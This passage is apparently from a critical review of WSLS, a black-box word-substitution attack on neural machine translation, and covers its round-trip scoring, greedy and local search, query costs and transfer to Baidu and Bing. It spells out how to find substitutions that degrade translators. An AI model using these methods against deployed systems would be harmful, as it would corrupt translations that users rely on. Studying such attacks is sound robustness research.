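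E partly corrects for this by subtracting one reconstruction score from another. If a back-translator always writes "immediately" for "instantly", the original and altered sentences both lose points and the difference is unaffected. The subtraction does not help when the back-translator paraphrases the replacement word itself. Suppose an attacker changes "She wants to buy the house" to "She wants to purchase the house". The victim correctly writes "acheter" in French for both sentences, and the back-translator correctly turns it into "buy" each time. Only the original comes back intact, so E is positive although neither model has made a mistake. An attack that searches for high values of E will tend to favour rare synonyms for common words.

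Moon and colleagues also tested how well round-trip scores agree with human ratings of whole translation systems. For the three language pairs that WSLS attacked, the correlation between round-trip BLEU and human ratings (where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.83 for Chinese to English, 0.80 for English to German and 0.57 for English to Russian. These results reasonably support using the method on these pairs. For English to Czech, however, the correlation was −0.63, so people tended to give lower ratings to systems with better round-trip scores.

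These figures come from averages over many sentences, but an attacker has to judge one sentence at a time. In a review of this work in *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) notes that round-trip scores agreed only weakly with human ratings of single sentences, even when measures of meaning replaced BLEU. MD and MPD are averages, so this should affect them less than it affects the search that chooses the substitutions.

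Researchers still use round-trip translation when they lack reference translations. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for language models in 29 languages, has each model translate an English sentence into another language and then, in a separate request, back into English. A language model then compares the two English sentences, which should reduce the penalty for paraphrase. *M-GATE* lists as a limitation that this method mixes the quality of the forward and backward translations.

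### Errors on the return trip

People have long complained about this mixing. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, used Babelfish, a free online translator, to translate "Select this link to look at our home page" into Italian and back. The Italian was quite acceptable, but the English came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page". Someone who saw only the English would have wrongly blamed the translation into Italian.

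A mistake can also disappear in back-translation. Babelfish translated "tit for tat" into meaningless Portuguese, rendering "tit" as the name of a bird and leaving "tat" unchanged. Translating this back word by word restored the original phrase. Somers tested five online systems on four texts and found almost no correlation (−0.04) between the BLEU scores of the forward translations and those of the round trips. He attributed this to the systems falling back on word-for-word translation, which is easy to reverse, when a sentence was difficult. Neural systems do not work this way, so the figure is a poor guide to WSLS.

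Neural back-translators can repair mistakes for a different reason. They have learned which wording is likely. Moon and colleagues suggest that a model might shorten "Kim Jong Un" to "Kim" in the forward translation and the back-translator might restore the full name. Such repairs make an attack look weaker than it is. The back-translator's own mistakes make it look stronger, which is the more serious problem for claims about WSLS.

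*SemMT* (2020), which presents a method for finding bugs in translation software, counted where errors arise. It ran 500 English sentences through Google Translate into Chinese and back, and checked both translations by hand. It found 265 mistranslations, but in 148 of these the only problem was singular and plural, which Chinese nouns usually do not distinguish. Of the other 117, 87 arose on the way into Chinese and 30, or 26%, on the way back. Cases where both translations were wrong were counted as errors on the way into Chinese. The sentences were unusual, describing patterns in text such as lines with the word "dog" before a vowel, so the share of errors arising on the way back could be quite different for news.

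The same paper tests a way to detect automatically whether the forward or the back translation was at fault, by comparing Google's output with that of two other translators. The best method was right for 89 of the 117 errors (76%), compared with 87 for always blaming the forward translation.

The share of false alarms could be higher for an attack than for ordinary sentences. E rises when either model makes a mistake, so an attacker who tries many substitutions and keeps the one with the highest E will select for mistakes by either model. If the victim is robust and the back-translator is fragile, the search may mostly find sentences that break the back-translator.

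### The back-translator's training

Zhang and colleagues responded to this concern by pointing to the quality of their back-translators, which they call oracles. The English-to-Chinese oracle averaged 82.94 BLEU over six test sets, while the two victim models, translating in the other direction, averaged 36.71 and 41.55. They argue that when back-translation is this accurate, a poor reconstruction must result mostly from the victim model's errors.

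But 82.94 is an extraordinarily high score. Somers points out that even two human translators would not be expected to return a text to its exact original wording. The back-translator probably scored so high because it had already seen the Chinese sentences it was supposed to reconstruct. Zhang and colleagues first trained it on 1.25 million sentence pairs, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the NIST datasets, which are standard Chinese–English test sets and also the source of the attacked sentences.

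Other researchers have reported the same effect. *Rule-Based, Neural and LLM Back-Translation* (2024) gives round-trip scores as high as 70.57 BLEU for the minority language Ladin and explains that the sentences were in the training data. The scores were lower when a different model did the return translation.

Fine-tuning on these sentences is sensible because it makes back-translation as reliable as possible for the originals, so that little of their reconstruction error comes from the back-translator. But E also depends on the altered sentences, which the model had not seen. The score of 82.94 measures how well the model turns human translations of the original sentences back into Chinese. Zhang and colleagues give no score for how well it handles machine translations of altered sentences, which the attack depends on. Measuring that would require a correct Chinese translation of each new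 output, which is the missing-reference problem again.

Fine-tuning could even make E too large. Suppose the victim correctly translates the altered meeting sentence with "growth", but the back-translator has memorized the original and writes the Chinese for "development". The reconstruction is then closer to the original than to the altered sentence, so S(x′, x̂′) falls and E rises even though the victim's translation is correct. Memorization also raises S(x, x̂), which makes a larger drop possible. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happened in the WSLS experiments.

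Oksanen has since shown that fine-tuning can have this kind of effect in a different setting. He planted errors in translated manuals for farm machinery and had a small language model translate them back into English. Excluding one type of error that he could not measure reliably, 87% of the planted errors were still visible in the English before fine-tuning, and 67% were after fine-tuning on other manuals from the same manufacturer. Visibility fell most, from 94% to 30%, where he had weakened "must" to "should". In one case, the Estonian meant that used oil should be collected, but the fine-tuned model wrote that it "must be collected".

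This did not show up in the usual quality scores. On the unmodified manuals, chrF rose from 50.9 to 70.7. Almost all of the gain came from passages close to the training text, where chrF rose from 52.6 to 83.0. On new text it rose only from 48.5 to 50.6. The model had 1.7 billion parameters and the manuals were very repetitive, so these percentages would not apply to news translation. They do show that a back-translator's score can improve while its output becomes less faithful to its input.

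Moon and colleagues had already found that the back-translator with the highest BLEU score is not always the best one for evaluating translations. They used eight German-to-English models to evaluate 22 English-to-German systems. Google's model had the highest BLEU score (46.96, against 42.68 for Microsoft's), but round-trip scores calculated with Microsoft's model agreed better with human ratings (0.845 against 0.797). Weak back-translators did worse still, with the least trained model reaching only 0.509.

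In *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* (2022), Lai, Yang and colleagues reported that false successes remained despite the fine-tuning. They proposed a second round trip starting from the target language. The 2023 TransFool paper also includes tests with other back-translators.

Memorisation is less of a concern in the WSLS paper's German and Russian experiments. Zhang and colleagues attacked sentences from the 2019 test sets of WMT, an annual translation competition. They fine-tuned the back-translators on 90% of the test sets from previous years and kept the rest for validation. The back-translators scored 54.83 from German and 57.24 from Russian according to the paper's text, or 56.19 and 58.16 according to its table. Both pairs are far below 82.94, and probably closer to what a good back-translator achieves on sentences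 it has not seen.

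## 2021: how local search chooses its substitutions

An attacker can use E to score any altered sentence, but a 20-word sentence with ten candidates per word allows more than 48 million four-word changes. WSLS first builds one altered sentence greedily, one substitution at a time. It then tries to improve it by undoing one substitution and making another elsewhere.

*Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) studies the same problem for text classifiers. An attacker picks at most one candidate at each position and wants the combination with the highest score. The problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm finds the best combination quickly in every case, and attackers settle for a good one.

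### Ten candidates for each word

White-box attackers usually looked for replacement words in the victim's own embedding space. Zhang and colleagues used embedding vectors from a masked language model instead, so that the attack would stay black-box. For each word wᵢ, they built a candidate set Wᵢ of the ten nearest words that passed a parser check. The parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure, was used to rule out positions such as punctuation marks and was meant to keep the sentence grammatical.

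The parser is pyltp, a toolkit for processing Chinese text from a research centre at the Harbin Institute of Technology. Its documentation, HIT-SCIR's *欢迎使用 pyltp* (2017), lists part-of-speech tagging and dependency parsing (linking each word to the word it depends on) among its functions. The WSLS paper does not name a parser for the English sentences in its German and Russian experiments.

A parser cannot filter out antonyms such as "won" and "lost", because they play the same grammatical role. Distance in the embedding space does not separate them either, because models learn word vectors from context, and opposites appear in much the same contexts. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the nearest neighbours of some common words in GloVe, a widely used set of vectors. The top five for "expensive" were "pricey", "cheaper",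 "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". For "east" they were "west", "north", "south", "southeast" and "northeast", none of which could replace it without changing the meaning.

Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier attacks because a word's neighbours may include its antonyms. Yet they draw their own candidates from the same kind of neighbourhood, and their round-trip definition does not rule out antonyms.

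Mrkšić and colleagues had already developed a partial remedy. They adjusted existing vectors by pushing known antonyms apart and pulling known synonyms together, while keeping each word close to its other original neighbours. The nearest neighbours of "expensive" then became "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The classifier attacks in *Searching for a Search Method* used vectors of this kind for one of their three search spaces. The adjustment took under two minutes on a laptop, but it needs long lists of word pairs, in this case 12,802 pairs of antonyms and 31,828 of synonyms. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) calls this dependence a serious bottleneck for Turkish, where existing lists cover too little of the vocabulary. Suitable lists did exist for the English sentences that WSLS attacked.

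### A random or a greedy start

Scoring a trial sentence x′ takes one query to the victim model and one run of the back-translator. The original sentence's round-trip score is the same in every trial, so maximising E means finding the altered sentence that is least similar to its own round-trip translation.

The simplest way to build a first altered sentence is Random Order Greedy Replacement (ROGR). It picks the positions at random and goes through them in random order. At each position i it tries every candidate and keeps

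wᵢ* = argmax E(x, x′), over all w in Wᵢ

where x′ contains w at position i along with the substitutions already made. Only the choice of word is greedy. If the random draw lands on harmless positions, ROGR has to make do with them.

Greedy Order Greedy Replacement (GOGR) also chooses the position by its effect. At each step it tries every candidate at every position it has not yet changed, and makes the single best substitution:

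w* = argmax E(x, x′), over all unchanged positions i and all w in Wᵢ

GOGR repeats this until it has replaced 20% of the words. For the 20-word sentence, it tests 740 trial sentences, while ROGR tests 40. Zhang and colleagues present ROGR as the black-box counterpart of Michel and colleagues' kNN attack. But kNN, like GOGR, compares all positions before it makes a substitution, so GOGR is the closer match.

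Tests on classifiers suggest that the greedy order can be worth the extra queries. *Searching for a Search Method* also compared greedy and random orders, though its attacks stopped as soon as the label changed. On Yelp reviews, with one source of candidates, the greedy order fooled a classifier on 93.2% of texts with an average of 3,668 queries, while the random order fooled it on 72.3% with an average of 279. On shorter film reviews, with candidates from a thesaurus, the success rates were closer, at 59.4% for the greedy order and 53.4% for the random order.

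GOGR never reconsiders a substitution, which is a weakness when substitutions interact. Liu and colleagues measured such an interaction in a sentiment classifier. Substituting in "get" raised the probability of the "negative" label by 2.92 millionths on its own, but by 4.77 millionths if "cinema" had already replaced another word. Both effects are tiny, but the second being larger violates the assumption of diminishing returns behind the usual guarantee for greedy algorithms. In their wider experiments, a purely greedy search consistently succeeded less often than one that could also remove or exchange words. Interactions are probably at least as common in translation, where one changed word can alter everything the decoder generates after it.

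### Word saliency

Before it starts revising, WSLS ranks the positions in the sentence. It hides each word in turn and asks the masked language model M how probable that word is in its place. The word saliency is

S(x, wᵢ) = 1 − P(wᵢ | x̄ᵢ, M)

where x̄ᵢ is the sentence with wᵢ hidden. If the model gives "patient" a probability of 0.7 in "The doctor examined the ___", its saliency is 0.3. A word that the model considers almost impossible has a saliency close to 1.

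Zhang and colleagues take high saliency to mark a weak position, and say a word's probability might be low either because many other words fit the gap or because the sentence has a rare structure. If many words fit, a replacement is likely to look natural, but the victim may translate it well. A rare structure is more promising for an attacker, since the victim has probably seen few examples of it. Neither reason involves the victim directly. A surname, for instance, has high saliency because nobody could guess it from the context, yet a translation system may just copy it.

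The ranking needs no queries to the victim. The attacker computes it once, before the local search, and stores the results.

The Chinese word for "development" has two characters, and if only one is hidden, a model can often predict it from the other. Cui, Che and colleagues (2019), in *Pre-Training with Whole Word Masking for Chinese BERT*, therefore trained a model by hiding all the characters of a word together. WSLS uses a model of this type for each source language. Its formula has a single probability for each word, but the WSLS paper does not explain how to combine the probabilities of several characters.

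### Three operations and three walks

The local search works on a complete altered sentence and uses three operations:

- Mute restores the original word at a position where the attack has replaced it.
- Prune limits the search for a new substitution to the unreplaced positions with the highest saliency. The experiments kept five.
- Tabu forbids the next step to touch the position that has just changed, so that the search does not immediately undo its own work. The idea comes from tabu search, a general optimisation method from the 1980s.

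A walk combines these operations to move one substitution from one position to another, so the number of replaced words stays the same.

The saliency walk tries muting each substitution in turn, starting with the position of lowest saliency. This order keeps the substitutions at supposedly weak positions in place longest. For each muted position, the walk tries every candidate at each of the five positions that survive pruning. With four replacements and ten candidates per word, this produces at most 200 trial sentences.

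In the random walk, the attacker mutes one substitution at random and tries candidates at other positions. The search moves to the best of these trials even if it is worse than the sentence it started from. Without such a step, the search would get stuck at any sentence that no single exchange could improve. The tabu always carries over to the next walk. The description of this walk does not mention pruning, but the paper's experimental settings include it here too.

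The certain walk is a saliency walk without pruning. It tries substitutions at every unreplaced position, up to 640 trials for the same 20-word sentence, so it can find good substitutions at positions that the saliency walk would prune.

One round consists of a saliency walk, a random walk, a certain walk, another random walk and another certain walk. Zhang and colleagues add two rules for stopping early. Under the first, the saliency walk ends as soon as a trial scores at least as high as the walk's starting sentence, and the next walk continues from that trial. If no trial does so, the starting sentence carries over and the tabu lapses. The certain walk presumably follows the same rule, since the paper describes it as differing only in pruning. Under the second rule, whenever a trial in any walk beats the best score so far, the search abandons the round and starts a new one from that trial.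 The attack ends when a whole round passes without a new best score.

Each round begins from the best sentence so far, so the first rule affects the saliency walk only when there is a tie. The rule is more useful in the certain walk, because the random walk before it may have lowered the score.

In pseudocode, with E(trial) short for E(x, trial), the whole attack runs as follows.

```
PREPARATION
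for each position i in sentence x:
    W[i] = the 10 nearest words to x[i] that pass the parser check
    saliency[i] = 1 - P(x[i] | the other words)

GREEDY START (GOGR)
current = x
repeat until current differs from x in 20% of its words:
    score every candidate at every unreplaced position
    current = current with the highest-scoring substitution
best = current

LOCAL SEARCH
START OF ROUND:
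tabu = none
for walk in [saliency, random, certain, random, certain]:

    mute = replaced positions except tabu, lowest saliency first
    if walk is random:
        mute = one position from mute, drawn at random

    open = unreplaced positions
    if walk is saliency or random:
        open = the 5 positions in open with the highest saliency

    for each r in mute, each i in open, each w in W[i]:
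        trial = current with r restored and w placed at i
        if E(trial) > E(best):
            best = trial
            current = trial
            go to START OF ROUND
        if walk is not random and E(trial) >= E(current):
            current = trial
            tabu = i
            go to the next walk

    if walk is random:
        current = the highest-scoring trial of this walk
        tabu = the position of its new word
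    else:
        tabu = none

return best
```

The search must end, because each new round requires a strictly higher score and the number of possible sentences is finite, but the result is not guaranteed to be close to the best combination. Liu and colleagues proved such a guarantee for their own local search, which inserts, deletes or exchanges one substitution at a time and always takes the best of the three. Their proof assumes that the score is never negative, but E is negative whenever round-trip translation preserves an altered sentence better than the original.

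### A worked example

In this example, the attack replaces two words in the sentence "Local farmers quickly sold fresh vegetables", and each word has two candidate substitutes. The numbers in the table are invented. The columns give E, in BLEU points, for each candidate alone and paired with each of three others.

| Original word (saliency) | Candidate | Alone | With "marketed" | With "peasants" | With "greens" |
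|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local (0.80) | regional | 6 | 33 | 21 | 27 |
| | nearby | 9 | 35 | 24 | 29 |
| farmers (0.70) | growers | 14 | 37 | – | 34 |
| | peasants | 18 | 41 | – | 38 |
| quickly (0.90) | rapidly | 5 | 31 | 20 | 26 |
| | swiftly | 7 | 32 | 22 | 28 |
| sold (0.75) | traded | 22 | – | 34 | 33 |
| | marketed | 30 | – | 41 | 35 |
| fresh (0.40) | new | 16 | 38 | 29 | 36 |
| | raw | 20 | 39 | 31 | 58 |
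| vegetables (0.85) | greens | 24 | 35 | 38 | – |
| | crops | 12 | 34 | 26 | – |

If ROGR happens to draw "farmers" and then "quickly", it chooses "peasants" and then "swiftly", and finishes with a score of 22.

GOGR starts with "marketed", which scores highest on its own (30). The best word to add is then "peasants", which raises the score to 41. But "raw" and "greens" together score 58, the highest of all 60 possible pairs, perhaps because the victim model treats "raw greens" as colours. GOGR never tries this pair because "marketed" scored higher at the first step.

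GOGR's pair and the better pair have no word in common, so no single exchange leads from one to the other. The search has to go through a pair that contains one word from each, and all four of those score less than 41, so it must temporarily accept a worse sentence.

Suppose that pruning keeps two positions instead of five, since the sentence is so short. The search then proceeds like this:

1. The saliency walk may place new words only at "quickly" and "vegetables", the most salient of the unreplaced positions. It first restores "farmers" and keeps "marketed", for a best score of 35. Then it restores "sold" and keeps "peasants", for a best score of 38. Neither reaches 41, so the sentence stays as it was.
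2. The random walk happens to restore "sold". The best available pair is "peasants" and "greens", and the search accepts it although the score falls from 41 to 38. The position of "vegetables" is now tabu.
3. The certain walk cannot touch "greens", so it restores "farmers" and tries every candidate at the other four positions. Only "raw" reaches 38, and its score of 58 is a new best.

A new round starts from "Local farmers quickly sold raw greens". It finds nothing better, and the attack returns that sentence.

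The saliency ranking did not help here. "Fresh" had low saliency, so the first two walks excluded it, and the search found "raw" only because the certain walk does not prune. The result also differs in meaning from the original, since fresh vegetables need not be raw or green, but the search does not penalise this.

### From classifiers to translators

WSLS adapts word saliency from an attack on text classifiers by researchers at the same university. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, called their method PWWS. It needs the probability P(y | x) that the victim assigns to the correct class y, and has four steps:

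1. For each word, list the synonyms in WordNet, a large lexical database of English. For a name, add another name of the same type that is common in texts of other classes.
2. Try each candidate and keep the one that lowers P(y | x) most. Call this fall ΔPᵢ*.
3. Replace the original word with an "unknown" marker and measure how far the probability falls. This fall is the saliency S(x, wᵢ).
4. Rank the words by softmax(S(x))ᵢ · ΔPᵢ*, and substitute from the top down until the label changes.

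The softmax function turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1. In one film review, replacing "funny" with "laughable" changed the prediction from "positive" with 97% confidence to "negative" with 75% confidence.

The measurement in step 3 derives from research on interpreting neural networks. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) judged the importance of a word, or of any other part of a network's input or internal state, by how much erasing it harmed the network's decision.

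| | PWWS, for classifiers | WSLS, for translators |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | WordNet synonyms and similar names | Ten nearest words in an embedding space that pass a parser check |
| Effect of a substitution | Fall in the probability of the correct class | E, from a round-trip translation |
| Word saliency | Fall in that probability without the word | 1 minus the word's probability in context |
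| Use of saliency | Helps to set the order of replacement | Orders and prunes the local search |
| Later revision | None | Exchanges substitutions between positions |
| End of the attack | The label changes | A full round brings no new best |

Some of these changes were necessary because a translation model returns neither a class probability nor a label to flip. PWWS can stop after one or two replacements if those flip the label, and on film reviews it changed less than 4% of the words. WSLS always replaces its full 20% of the words, even if the first substitution has already ruined the translation.

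The switch from WordNet to an embedding space was less necessary. WordNet is an English database, so it would not have helped with Chinese sentences, but Zhang and colleagues could have kept it for English ones, where it would have helped prevent words from being replaced with their antonyms.

Using a masked language model for saliency saves queries. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) point out in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* that attacks which rank words by removing them one at a time are still among the most common on classifiers. These attacks need one query per word before they make any substitutions, or an average of 215 queries for film reviews averaging 215 words. The method Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert propose first removes whole sentences to find the most influential one, then tests the words in it. This lowered the average for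 a successful attack on one model from 425 queries to 362.

But with this change, saliency measures how predictable a word is, whereas in PWWS it measures how much the victim model relies on the word. WSLS therefore ranks words the same way for every victim.

Even in its original form, saliency was only modestly useful for ordering words. Ren and colleagues also tested an attack that ordered words by saliency alone and one that went from left to right. Across six combinations of model and dataset, the saliency order did more damage than the left-to-right order in three, less in two and the same in one. Full PWWS beat both every time, so most of the benefit came from ΔPᵢ*, the measured effect of the best substitution. This is consistent with the formula, in which a 0.1 increase in saliency raises a word's softmax weight by only about 11%.

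In its first step, GOGR tries every candidate at every position on the victim model, which shows how much a substitution at each position can damage the translation. These scores are the translation equivalent of ΔPᵢ*. WSLS could use them to rank positions without extra queries, but it prunes by the masked language model's probabilities instead. In the worked example, ranking by these scores would have put "fresh" above "quickly" and "Local".

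*TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a later attack from the same university, does learn from its own trials. It targets classifiers that return a label without probabilities, which is closer to the situation of someone attacking a translator. It first changes many words at random until the label is wrong. A local search then reduces the number of changes, guided by estimates of each word's importance based on how earlier substitutions affected the label.

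## 2021: what local search achieved and what it cost

Zhang and colleagues tested WSLS on translation from Chinese into English and from English into German and Russian. They trained two Chinese-to-English victim models on 1.25 million sentence pairs: RNNsearch, an early recurrent network, and a six-layer Transformer. For German and Russian, they attacked the models that had won those parts of the 2019 WMT competition. All four models are now old, so the results show what the search could do to systems of that time.

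The Chinese sentences came from six NIST test sets. The researchers removed sentences longer than 50 words, and noisy ones for which online translators could not identify the language, which left 5,589 of 7,688. They replaced 20% of the words in each remaining sentence. The baselines were AST-lexical, which replaces random words without checking the effect, and the two greedy methods, ROGR, which picks positions at random, and GOGR, which picks the most damaging position at each step.

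The table gives the Mean Decrease in round-trip BLEU, with the Mean Percentage Decrease in brackets. The Chinese figures are averages over the six test sets.

| Victim model | BLEU before the attack | AST-lexical | ROGR | GOGR | WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNNsearch, Chinese–English | 47.34 | 25.78 (43.2%) | 33.12 (69.4%) | 43.13 (92.6%) | 43.45 (93.9%) |
| Transformer, Chinese–English | 62.12 | 34.28 (48.6%) | 42.96 (70.8%) | 56.97 (94.4%) | 57.51 (95.6%) |
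| WMT19 winner, English–German | 61.87 | 26.47 (42.8%) | 38.78 (64.2%) | 52.85 (90.7%) | 54.57 (92.2%) |
| WMT19 winner, English–Russian | 57.60 | 28.02 (43.0%) | 36.59 (66.6%) | 49.21 (91.2%) | 49.92 (92.5%) |

Choosing the positions greedily raised the Mean Decrease far more than the local search did. On the Transformer, GOGR's Mean Decrease was 14.01 points higher than ROGR's, and the local search added 0.54. Across the four models, the greedy choice of positions accounted for 89% to 97% of the gap between ROGR and WSLS.

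Zhang and colleagues conclude that WSLS is superior to GOGR. WSLS starts from GOGR's sentence and returns a different one only if that scores higher, so it could hardly have done worse. Only the size of the gain is informative, and it ranged from 0.32 to 1.72 points. But GOGR left little room for improvement, since sentences kept on average only 6% to 9% of their original score after it. The local search removed roughly a fifth or a sixth of that remainder.

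### What a 95% loss means

BLEU can fall by 95% even when most of the sentence comes back intact. For example, if the round trip gets the 7th, 13th and 19th words of a 25-word sentence wrong, the BLEU score is 65, close to the Transformer's average before the attack. An attacker then replaces the 3rd, 5th, 10th, 16th and 22nd words. Suppose each replacement comes back as a different word, perhaps only a synonym, and the rest of the sentence comes back as before.

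Seventeen of the 25 words still match, but no four in a row do, so BLEU without a correction is zero and the loss is 100%. Common corrections for such zeros would leave a score of about 8 or 12, still a loss of more than 80%. The high percentages in the table therefore show that the round trip produces mismatches at many points in the sentence, not that the translation has become nonsense.

This may also explain part of GOGR's advantage. It tries every position, so it can find the substitutions that best break up the remaining runs of matching words. ROGR's random positions may fall close together, or next to words that were already wrong. Some of the benefit of choosing positions well could therefore come from how BLEU counts word sequences rather than from weaknesses in the victim model.

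The two Chinese-to-English models may also have been vulnerable to rare words. Their vocabularies contained only the 30,000 most frequent words, and models of this kind usually convert any other word to an "unknown" marker, so an attacker could do damage just by choosing a rare word. This can't be the main explanation for the results, because the German and Russian models split rare words into smaller pieces and lost almost as much.

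### Where the time went

Zhang and colleagues also tested variants of the attack on the Transformer, using the 617 sentences they had kept from NIST 2002. Two of the variants dropped word saliency and used only random and certain walks.

| Attack | Starting sentence | Local search | Minutes per sentence | Mean Decrease | Mean Percentage Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROGR | – | None | 0.34 | 48.09 | 70.36% |
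| GOGR | – | None | 2.87 | 65.34 | 95.25% |
| WSLS | GOGR | Standard, with saliency | 8.23 | 66.03 | 96.24% |
| Variant 1 | GOGR | Random and certain walks | 25.47 | 67.10 | 96.60% |
| Variant 2 | ROGR | Random and certain walks | 33.27 | 65.62 | 94.81% |

GOGR takes about two and a half minutes longer per sentence than ROGR and adds 17.25 points, while WSLS takes more than five minutes longer than GOGR and adds another 0.69. At that speed, WSLS running on one machine, one sentence at a time, would need about three and a half days for NIST 2002 and about a month for all six sets.

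Local search worked well even when it started from ROGR's poor sentences, raising the Mean Decrease from 48.09 to 65.62, slightly above GOGR's. But it took more than eleven times as long as GOGR, and its Mean Percentage Decrease was slightly lower. Both methods were probably approaching the largest possible decrease, since the Transformer's round-trip score on this test set was only 70.90 before the attack.

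Zhang and colleagues justify word saliency as a good trade-off between damage and time. The standard search, which uses saliency, took about a third as long as the variant without it, but improved on GOGR by only 0.69 points, compared with 1.76 for the variant.

The variants also use a different sequence of walks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of saliency. A more useful test would have kept the standard sequence and pruned to five random positions instead of the five most salient. If that had worked equally well, the saving would have come from trying fewer positions, not from the masked language model's ranking.

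*Searching for a Search Method* includes this kind of control for attacks on text classifiers. Attacks that ranked words by importance succeeded more often than attacks that took them in random order, except when very few queries were allowed. But the rankings came from the victim's own responses, so the result does not carry over to WSLS.

In the same benchmark, searching more widely also helped only a little. Beam search keeps several altered sentences at each step, while greedy search keeps one. In one test on Yelp reviews, keeping eight raised the success rate by only 2.4 percentage points but took more than five times as many queries. Zhang and colleagues did not compare WSLS with beam search or a genetic algorithm, so their results do not show whether WSLS was a good use of the extra time. Liu and colleagues did make such comparisons for classifiers. Their local search usually needed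 about a tenth as many queries as genetic and similar algorithms, with success rates at least as high.

### Estimating the number of queries

The WSLS paper reports running times but not query counts, so the figures below are estimates calculated from the rules of the search. They assume a sentence of 25 words, ten candidates for each word and five replacements. The sentence length is realistic, since Cheng and colleagues describe a Chinese–English training set of the same size and origin that averages about 22 Chinese words per sentence.

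For GOGR, the number of positions left to try falls by one after each replacement:

10 × (25 + 24 + 23 + 22 + 21) = 1,150 queries

The attacker must also run the back-translator 1,150 times. ROGR needs only 10 × 5 = 50 queries.

For the walks in one full round of local search, the cost is the number of restored words times the number of open positions times the ten candidates:

- Saliency walk: 5 × 5 × 10 = 250 queries
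- Each of the two random walks: 1 × 20 × 10 = 200 queries
- Each of the two certain walks: 5 × 20 × 10 = 1,000 queries

One round takes at most 250 + 2 × 200 + 2 × 1,000 = 2,650 queries, the total if no walk stops early. The paper's settings prune the random walks to five positions, which removes 300 queries, and the tabu protects one replaced word in each certain walk, which removes another 400 and leaves 1,950.

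The number of rounds also varies, but the published times allow a rough check. WSLS took just under three times as long as GOGR, so if every trial takes equally long, WSLS used about 3,300 queries, about 2,150 of them after the greedy start. Sadrizadeh and colleagues later reported averages of 1,262 to 1,782 queries per sentence for WSLS, using other models and data.

For a sentence of n words with k candidates per word, GOGR needs about k(0.18n² + 0.1n) queries, and a certain walk needs up to 0.16kn². Both counts grow with the square of the sentence length because a longer sentence has more positions to try and more words to replace. The table uses ten candidates per word and the upper limit for a round.

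| Words in the sentence | Words replaced | ROGR | GOGR | One round of local search | GOGR plus one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 190 | 580 | 770 |
| 25 | 5 | 50 | 1,150 | 2,650 | 3,800 |
| 50 | 10 | 100 | 4,550 | 9,300 | 13,850 |

The 50-word limit on the NIST sentences also kept the number of queries down. If each of the 5,589 sentences had 25 words, the greedy phase alone would still need about 6.4 million queries. Wallace, Stern and Song had submitted only about 4.5 million sentences to copy three commercial translators.

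### Baidu and Bing

Zhang and colleagues attacked commercial systems by transfer. They submitted the NIST 2002 sentences they had altered to attack their own two models to Baidu and Bing, then translated the English output back into Chinese with their usual back-translator. The table gives the remaining round-trip BLEU, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Online translator | Model used to make the attack | Original sentences | ROGR | GOGR | WSLS |
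|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | RNNsearch | 41.81 | 19.96 | 18.30 | 18.61 |
| Baidu | Transformer | 41.81 | 19.64 | 16.89 | 17.30 |
| Bing | RNNsearch | 38.15 | 17.59 | 15.29 | 15.51 |
| Bing | Transformer | 38.15 | 17.13 | 14.82 | 14.68 |

WSLS lowered the scores by more than 22 points in every case, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence of high transferability. But GOGR did slightly better in three of the four comparisons, and WSLS was ahead by only 0.14 points in the fourth. So the extra minutes of local search brought no overall benefit against a new system.

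The greedy choice of positions also lost most of its advantage on Baidu and Bing. GOGR beat ROGR, which picks positions at random, by 17.25 points on the Transformer itself, but the same sentences gave it a lead of only 2.75 points on Baidu and 2.31 on Bing. ROGR produced about 90% or more of the drop that WSLS achieved there. An attacker targeting only Baidu or Bing could have done almost as well with perhaps 50 queries to a local model instead of thousands.

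This shrinkage is a point in favour of the search, because GOGR's lead seems to depend on the particular English that the attacked model produced. If the lead had come mainly from choosing words that the back-translator always paraphrases, it should have persisted when the victim changed, since the back-translator stayed the same. The English may have contained the victim's own errors or unusual wording that the back-translator handled badly.

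The part of the drop that ROGR also achieved is harder to interpret. The back-translator had seen the original sentences, so it may handle any altered version less well, even if Baidu translated that version perfectly. The transfer test did not include AST-lexical, which would have shown how far the scores fall after random substitutions. In *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation Using Paraphrase*, Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues (2022) used a stricter test that subtracted the damage to the source sentence. They found much weaker transfer, with attacks made on a single system seldom carrying over to another.

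### Scoring the attack with its own objective

WSLS maximises E, and Mean Decrease is the average of E, so the search and the evaluation use the same victim model, back-translator and BLEU score. The more sentences a search tries, the more likely it is to pick one that scores well because of a back-translation mistake, so the risk is greater with 3,000 sentences than with 50.

The transfer test changed the victim model but kept the same back-translator and BLEU. It would have been just as easy to keep the victim's translations and rescore them with a different back-translator or with chrF. Bilingual readers could also have checked a sample of the translations. The WSLS paper reports neither check, so its estimate of the damage depends on a single way of measuring it.

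### What happened to the meaning

The paper also reports no human check of whether the altered sentences kept their meaning, and its examples suggest that they often did not. The successful version of the attack on the sentence about the meeting also replaced "conference" with "convention" and "high and new technologies" with "high-level leadership", so officials get the credit instead of technology.

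RNNsearch translated the new claim about leadership correctly. Its clear mistake was turning the chairman of the convention into "the chairman of the npc standing committee", a specific post in China's legislature that the source does not mention. Baidu made a similar mistake with the same sentence, giving "the president of the National People's Congress". Both errors could be embarrassing in a news report, but each affects a single phrase in an otherwise readable translation.

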